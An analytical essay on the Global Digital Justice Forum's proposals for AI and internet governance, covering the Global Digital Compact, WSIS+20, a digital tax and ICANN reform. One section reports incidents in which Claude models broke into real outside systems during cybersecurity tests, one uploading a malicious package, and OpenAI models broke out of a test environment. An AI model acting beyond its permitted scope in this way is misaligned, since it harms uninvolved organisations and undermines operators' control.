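Both groups wanted binding oversight, and the nuclear ban appears in almost the same words in the Forum's submission and in one of the ideas behind the institute's paper. They disagreed about what to fix first. The institute's participants focused on whether AI systems work safely and fairly, and saw voluntary safety measures by companies as a useful minimum. The Forum thought that even a safe and fair system could leave a poor country paying a foreign company for something built from its own people's data.

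The UN's session on AI on 25 May 2023 was not noticeably long-termist either. In their letter of 19 May, Eneström and Gatete (2023) named two briefers, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and a representative of Microsoft. They asked how to turn principles into practical measures, how regulators and innovators could work together, and how AI could support the Sustainable Development Goals. TechRepublic quoted Marcus that year as calling deliberate misinformation the biggest near-term risk of generative AI. Singapore's delegate favoured a "balanced approach" between innovation and risk (Wong, 2023, *Intervention by First Secretary Matthew Wong of Singapore*). The two ambassadors did not ask who owned the technology, so the Forum had reason to feel that the UN was neglecting market power, though long-termism does not seem to have been the cause.

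### The charge in the light of 2026

The Forum's accusation may be truer of the wider public debate in 2023 than of the UN's discussions. The Forum was also making a claim about priorities, which two later developments help to test.

AI has remained highly concentrated. According to 2021 figures cited by the United Nations, the United States and China had half of the world's hyperscale data centres (very large sites that run cloud services) and 70% of AI talent. In July 2026 the Forum and another coalition, the Global South Alliance, stated that a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, but they gave no source. The two data centre figures measure different things, so they do not show a rise from 50% to 90%. Both support the Forum's view that most countries depend on technology controlled elsewhere.

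The other development is harder to fit into the Forum's account. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models tended to ignore or misread evidence that their targets were real. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) noted that OpenAI had recently disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

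These failures were limited. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what had happened and no goals beyond the assigned tasks, and it believed that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents. Still, many people in 2023 considered AI systems acting outside their operators' control a distant worry, and within about three years such systems had affected real organisations.

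The incidents also expose a gap in the Forum's plan. They happened during testing, so a check triggered by deployment would have come too late. The Forum asked for assessments "at every stage" of development, but it tied them to specific uses, and a general-purpose model under test may not have a specific use yet. The Future of Life Institute's participants were clearer, warning that safety efforts concentrated on deployment and neglected research and development. Even an earlier assessment might not have been enough, since Anthropic's own pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

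The incidents do, however, support the Forum's case for oversight. Anthropic found them by searching its own records, decided when to publish, and then arranged an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR. A less open company might have said nothing. The Forum was right to want public authorities to have power over AI companies and to say that concentrated ownership deserved more attention. But it was wrong to treat work on future dangers as a distraction from these problems, because that work could have strengthened its argument for binding rules.

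### From the Compact to Geneva

The Forum wanted binding AI standards, but the Compact did not include them. Governments committed to upholding international human rights law throughout the life of AI systems, and the UN began consultations on a scientific panel and a global dialogue (Cavello, 2025, in *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact*). The panel is closer to what the Future of Life Institute's participants had requested than to anything in the Forum's submission. The UN had already recommended an advisory body on AI in an earlier road map, so this similarity does not show that the participants persuaded it.

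The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The Dialogue lets governments compare their approaches, but its conclusions do not bind them.

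In Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a written submission dated 7 May, the coalition asked for:

- binding public accountability standards in place of voluntary safety commitments
- a precautionary approach to AI development and deployment
- an independent mechanism for risk assessments before high-risk systems enter use, with audits afterwards
- moratoria on high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist, and bans on uses incompatible with human rights law
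- a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all countries share a duty but richer ones must do more

Fifteen organisations signed the Forum's April 2023 submission. By July, when it issued a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, the Forum described itself as a coalition of 45 (CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026)). The full statement, published by CIPESA (2026), an African technology policy group, called for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously threatens human rights. Its examples included spyware, autonomous weapons, social scoring and software that recognises people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. The statement also developed the CERN idea, proposing a central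 hub that would coordinate research centres in different countries and give researchers from poorer countries access to computing power. This could make those researchers less dependent on commercial cloud services, but the centres would still need advanced chips, and the coalitions counted dominance of chip manufacturing among the sources of the large companies' power.

By 2026, the Forum no longer complained about long-termism. It objected that a "pro-industry approach" dominated debates on safety, and it cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for rapidly growing evidence of harm. That report covers loss of control as well as present harms, so the Forum was drawing on the kind of research it had seemed to dismiss in 2023. It had also narrowed its demand for mandatory advance assessments to high-risk systems. Neither 2026 text repeats the calls to break up AI monopolies, ban machine-controlled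 nuclear launches or reject source code clauses, although both criticise trade and intellectual property rules more generally.

The Forum wanted development and human rights together, but in Geneva support for the two came largely from different governments. The lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement by the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human rights law. Access to AI technology was the theme that came up most consistently. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South and called for benefit-sharing.

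The Forum and four other coalitions addressed AI in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, published on 31 July 2026. They urged governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue and not only a developmental one. They also pointed to the scientific panel's doubts about whether existing liability law could hold multinational companies responsible for harm from AI. They wanted governments to ban or suspend certain systems, including any that meaningfully increase chemical, biological or nuclear threats, a danger the Forum had not mentioned in its 2023 chapter on AI. They asked for the official summary of the meeting to adopt a precautionary approach as the baseline, and made recommendations for the next session, due in New York in May 2027.

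## Who should pay for digital development, and who should govern it?

Most poor countries could not afford the data pools, local AI models and public platforms that the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted. In its April 2023 submission, the Forum proposed raising some of the money through a Digital Development Tax on the companies that dominate digital services. The revenue would go into a Digital Solidarity Fund to finance public digital infrastructure in developing countries.

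### A tax on market share

The tax would apply to the "market share" of multinational companies at different layers of internet services, presumably including cloud computing, app stores and social media. Registries, the organisations that run domains such as .com, would pay fees on the names they sell.

Market share is awkward to tax because it is a percentage, not a sum of money. If a company has 60% of an advertising market worth $10 billion, a tax on its share is in practice a tax on its $6 billion of revenue. Governments could make the rate rise with market share, so that a dominant company paid a higher rate than a small rival. But they would have to agree on how to define each market, and a company with 90% of online searches would argue that it competes with television for advertising.

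The Forum did not suggest a rate for the tax or estimate how much it would raise. The revenue, rates and domain numbers below are invented to illustrate the scale. If the companies covered had combined revenue of $1 trillion a year and paid 0.5% of it, they would contribute $5 billion. If registries also paid $1 a year on each of 300 million domain names, the fund would receive $5.3 billion a year, just under $2 for each of the 2.7 billion people then offline. Guterres's policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023) called for $100 billion in pledges to a connectivity coalition by 2030. The fund would need almost 19 years to raise that much.

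At 5%, it would take about two years. But a tax on revenue doesn't depend on profit. An online retailer that keeps $4 of every $100 in sales would owe $5, while a software company with a 30% margin could pay comfortably. Taxing profits would be fairer, but companies can move profits to tax havens more easily than they can hide sales.

The UN cannot collect taxes, so governments would have to pass the necessary laws and send the money to the fund. Governments with large debts might prefer to keep it. The Forum wanted the fund to be "democratically governed" but did not say who would vote on how to spend the money.

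In *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), its comments on a text for the twenty-year review of WSIS, the Global Digital Justice Forum traced the tax to Guterres's *Our Common Agenda*. In his 2023 policy brief, Guterres left out the tax and suggested setting aside an agreed percentage of development aid for digital projects. By October 2025 the Forum was also asking, as a first step, for a global task force of governments and public finance experts to explore "solidarity levies" on digital companies. This request was more practical because the task force could work out what to tax, and at what rate, before anyone had to pay.

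### Raising money and providing services at home

The Forum also wanted national governments to use universal service funds. These usually collect a levy from telecoms operators and spend it on networks in places too poor or remote to be profitable. The Forum wanted the funds to pay for public access and free data allowances, support community-owned networks, and take account of how their spending affected women.

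Governments would also cap broadband prices, require private investment in infrastructure, and tax foreign internet providers and investors in digital businesses. These measures could conflict. An operator that has to build towers in mountain villages, charge a capped price and pay a new tax may decide to stay out of the country.

Tax reform could raise money without a new global fund. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *No digital justice without fiscal justice*, an appeal to the WSIS review, criticized outdated rules that tie taxation to a company's physical presence. A platform can sell advertising to thousands of shops in a country without having an office there. The Forum called for a UN tax convention that fully covered the digital economy, and for companies to publish the tax they pay in each country. It also wanted governments to stop taxing citizens' use of social media and mobile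 money, and to collect the revenue from multinational companies instead.

The Forum cited an estimate that a World Trade Organization moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions cost developing countries $56 billion in potential tariff revenue between 2017 and 2020. Sellers would probably have passed some of those duties on to local customers, so foreign companies would not have paid the full amount. The Forum also put illicit capital flight from developing countries at ten times global aid, but that total covers far more than technology companies, so it does not show how much digital tax reform would raise.

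The April submission also asked governments to provide email, video-conferencing and search engines as public goods, "just like postal services". Email is the easiest because people can already write to one another across different providers. A search engine is much harder, since it has to keep an up-to-date index of the web and decide which results to show first. A government that ran one could bury criticism, and it could read messages on its own email service unless they were encrypted. Elsewhere in the submission, the Forum supported encryption and opposed state intrusion, but it did not say who would run these services or whether private ones would continue.

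### What counts as public infrastructure?

The submission hardly uses the term "digital public infrastructure", which usually means shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange. Where the Forum touches on the subject, it asks for privacy safeguards and fair sharing of the benefits. It also asks for human rights assessments and gender audits to be built into the registry of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which lists open software and other shared digital resources.

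Guterres gave the idea more prominence. In his policy brief, he asked governments to develop common definitions and design principles, and asked international organisations to pool money to help governments plan these systems.

The Forum took up the subject on 8 October 2023 in Kyoto, at a session it helped organise at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. According to the session report, the IGF's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), the Tech Envoy, Gill, urged the UN to look beyond connectivity to digital public infrastructure. Alexandre Costa Barbosa, who works with the Weizenbaum Institute and Brazil's Homeless Workers Movement, warned that the term had no agreed definition and argued that large technology companies could therefore supply their own.

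A ministry could hire a foreign cloud company to run its national identity system. The ministry could call the system public because everyone would use it, even if the company owned the software and charged a large fee to move the records to a competitor. Open standards would make it easier to change suppliers, but they would not stop the ministry from using the system to track people.

In its 2025 comments, the Forum tried to close this gap. It wanted the definition to cover both the social purpose of a system and technical features such as open standards, with the state taking an active role. It also asked for rules on partnerships with private companies, to protect citizens' rights and control over data.

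### Why the Forum rejected "equal footing"

At the international level, the Forum mainly opposed what it called "equal-footing multistakeholderism", in which companies have the same standing as governments when making policy. It argued that companies have a conflict of interest because strict rules may reduce their profits. It also objected to the IGF's Leadership Panel, which promotes the meeting's conclusions to other policy bodies, because it saw the panel as a step towards "Big Tech governing itself". This concern seems exaggerated, since the IGF cannot make binding decisions.

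The Forum wanted a "strong and central role" for civil society, with governments responsible for the final decisions. It based this on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), where governments agreed the Tunis Agenda in 2005. The Agenda called for "enhanced cooperation" so that governments could deal with international internet policy "on an equal footing". This meant equality among governments, so Bolivia would have the same standing as the United States, but a company such as Google would not. The Agenda excluded day-to-day technical work that does not affect public policy from this cooperation.

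The Forum wanted a UN process for enhanced cooperation, separate from the IGF, but in 2023 it did not describe how the process would work. Its 2025 comments asked for a permanent agenda item on internet policy at the annual session of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. That would give governments a regular place to discuss the subject, but still no power to make binding rules.

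### ICANN and binding standards

The Forum thought the reform of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names and internet addresses, was incomplete. The United States gave up its formal oversight of these functions in 2016, but ICANN remained under US jurisdiction. The Forum wanted governments to give ICANN legal immunity and re-establish it as an international organisation "akin to the Red Cross".

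Immunity for ICANN would reduce the risk that a US court or sanctions order interferes with another country's domain, but it would also protect ICANN from legitimate complaints. A bidder who wrongly lost a valuable domain would need somewhere other than a US court to seek redress, and the Forum did not propose an alternative.

The Forum also wanted to add binding standards on security, data protection and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together) to the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty overseen by the UN's International Telecommunication Union. This would have given governments more direct influence over technology. The Forum hoped it would stop large companies from creating closed systems and prevent the internet from splitting into rival networks.

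A common standard could let people on different messaging services write to each other. But if researchers found a flaw in a security standard written into a treaty, governments might need years to change it. Agreement would also be difficult, since the United States and many of its allies refused to sign the International Telecommunication Regulations when governments last revised them, in 2012.

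### The Secretary-General's alternative

Guterres proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum where governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact. It would connect existing bodies, identify gaps and share lessons, but "would not seek to negotiate outcomes". ICANN and the IGF would continue their work. An advisory group drawn from governments, outside groups and the UN would help set the agenda, with new members every two years. Companies would take part through representative bodies. Guterres hoped this would keep narrow corporate interests from dominating.

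Five IT for Change staff members, including Gurumurthy and Chami, criticised the plan on the website Bot Populi. They thought it would repeat the IGF's main weakness, discussion that does not lead to decisions. They doubted that including small companies would offset the influence of large ones, and asked whether the new body was supposed to be the enhanced cooperation that WSIS had promised. They also called the policy brief's approach to pooled finance naive, warning that public-private partnerships leave poor countries dependent on companies. Their criticism of the finance approach goes too far, because the brief asked multilateral and regional organisations to set up the pooled funds.

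Guterres had cited the International Labour Organization (ILO) as a precedent for bringing different groups together. The IT for Change team replied that the ILO has clear rules on how countries nominate worker and employer representatives, which his proposal lacked. The objection is reasonable, but the ILO model is also a problem for the Global Digital Justice Forum. Employers' delegates at the ILO vote on international labour standards alongside governments and workers, which gives business more formal power than it would have had in the Digital Cooperation Forum.

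### The engineers' objection

The existing system also had prominent defenders. In July 2024, as governments negotiated the Compact, technical experts published *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024). It had 39 signatories, according to Bot Populi's *The imperatives of digital governance today*. They included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web (*Press Release*, 2024, from the same group of experts).

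The signatories argued that the internet works because it has no centre of control. Independent networks choose to connect, and engineers develop shared standards through open, consensus-based bodies. The signatories feared that parts of the draft Compact could lead to more centralised governance, and complained that outsiders had few ways to influence the talks. They accepted that governments had to deal with abuse, misinformation and inequality, which technical design alone could not solve.

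In August the Forum published a reply arguing that the existing system had entrenched the power of the largest technology companies. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since the engineers were defending the way networks exchange data, while the Forum was criticising the companies that had built businesses on those networks. A government can break up an advertising monopoly without changing how networks exchange data.

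The Tunis Agenda allows for this distinction by leaving routine technical work out of enhanced cooperation, but the Forum's demand for binding standards blurred it. If governments wrote interoperability and security rules into a treaty, they would take over some of the work the engineers wanted to keep voluntary, so the engineers' concern applies to that part of the Forum's plan.

### Who would restrain the governments?

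At the UN's session on internet governance on 13 April 2023, Helani Galpaya, head of the Asian research organisation LIRNEasia, said that South Asian governments had copied laws against hate speech or disinformation from countries such as Germany and Singapore (Galpaya, 2023, *Digital Global Compact Deep Dive on Internet Governance*). She said that without similar checks on government power, these laws could put people in jail. She added that platforms sometimes helped governments silence critics because they would otherwise have to leave the country.

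In the same remarks, Galpaya also criticised the existing system for the dominance of large companies and for "multistakeholder theatre", in which people appear to take part but governments make the final decisions elsewhere. In Kyoto that October, Galpaya argued that the UN had failed to hold its members to account for repressive digital laws, and that the Compact process had largely ignored this.

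As safeguards, the Forum proposed national agencies to review takedown orders, laws to protect digital publishers from political interference and surveillance, and a binding international agreement to hold states and companies to account. These would help in a country with independent courts, but a government that uses a disinformation law to arrest a journalist can ignore its other laws too. The Forum did not propose an international court or penalties for governments that broke the agreement. Such a government could also defend itself by citing its sovereignty over internet policy, which the Forum insisted others respect.

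The existing model does not solve this problem either, since neither ICANN nor a group of engineers can free a jailed journalist. At the Kyoto session, Megan Kathure of the Afronomicslaw network came closer to an answer by calling for consequences when governments or companies failed to act on their commitments. The Forum also came closer in 2025, when it asked for human rights assessments before international support projects deploy technology with surveillance capabilities. A donor can withhold money if a project fails the assessment, but that will not deter a government that can buy the technology itself.

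### What governments decided

The Compact adopted in September 2024 included neither the tax nor the Digital Cooperation Forum. Governments did agree that giving everyone a fair place in the digital economy would depend on "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The Global Digital Justice Forum later quoted this passage. Governments also promised more investment in digital public infrastructure.

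The Compact kept the wording from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), under which companies and others take part in governance "within their respective roles and responsibilities". Both sides could cite this wording in support of their position. In a statement published by ARTICLE 19, a group of civil society organisations welcomed the Compact's explicit recognition of the multistakeholder model. The Forum cited the same phrase as evidence that different participants should have different roles.

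The Forum had another chance in the WSIS review, which governments completed on 17 December 2025 by adopting the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). The G77 wanted new funding mechanisms and the United States opposed them, according to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025). The EU and others preferred to make better use of existing funds. As a compromise, governments invited the ITU to set up an internal UN task force, working "within existing resources", to study the gaps and report in 2027. The Forum had wanted governments and tax experts to design a levy, but the task force will consist of UN bodies and has no specific instruction to consider one.

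The resolution endorses universal service funds and community networks, and asks international lenders to make digital technology part of their regular work. It also stresses the "critical importance" of private investment. Governments recognised "multiple models and definitions" of digital public infrastructure and left each society to choose its own. This gives poor countries freedom to design their own systems, but it also allows the corporate definitions Barbosa had warned about.

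Governments reaffirmed enhanced cooperation but did not add the Forum's statement that such cooperation was distinct from the IGF. They also welcomed the creation of the Leadership Panel and made the IGF a permanent UN body. Almost a year later, in APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, an adviser to the review called the resolution "largely rhetorical and aspirational" but thought it was all that governments could have agreed on.

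The IGF will also have a new dialogue for governments that other groups can join. During the talks, the idea of a separate section for governments raised concerns about preserving the IGF's mixed character. Global Partners Digital said it was still unclear whether the dialogue would add anything to the sessions the IGF already holds for parliamentarians.
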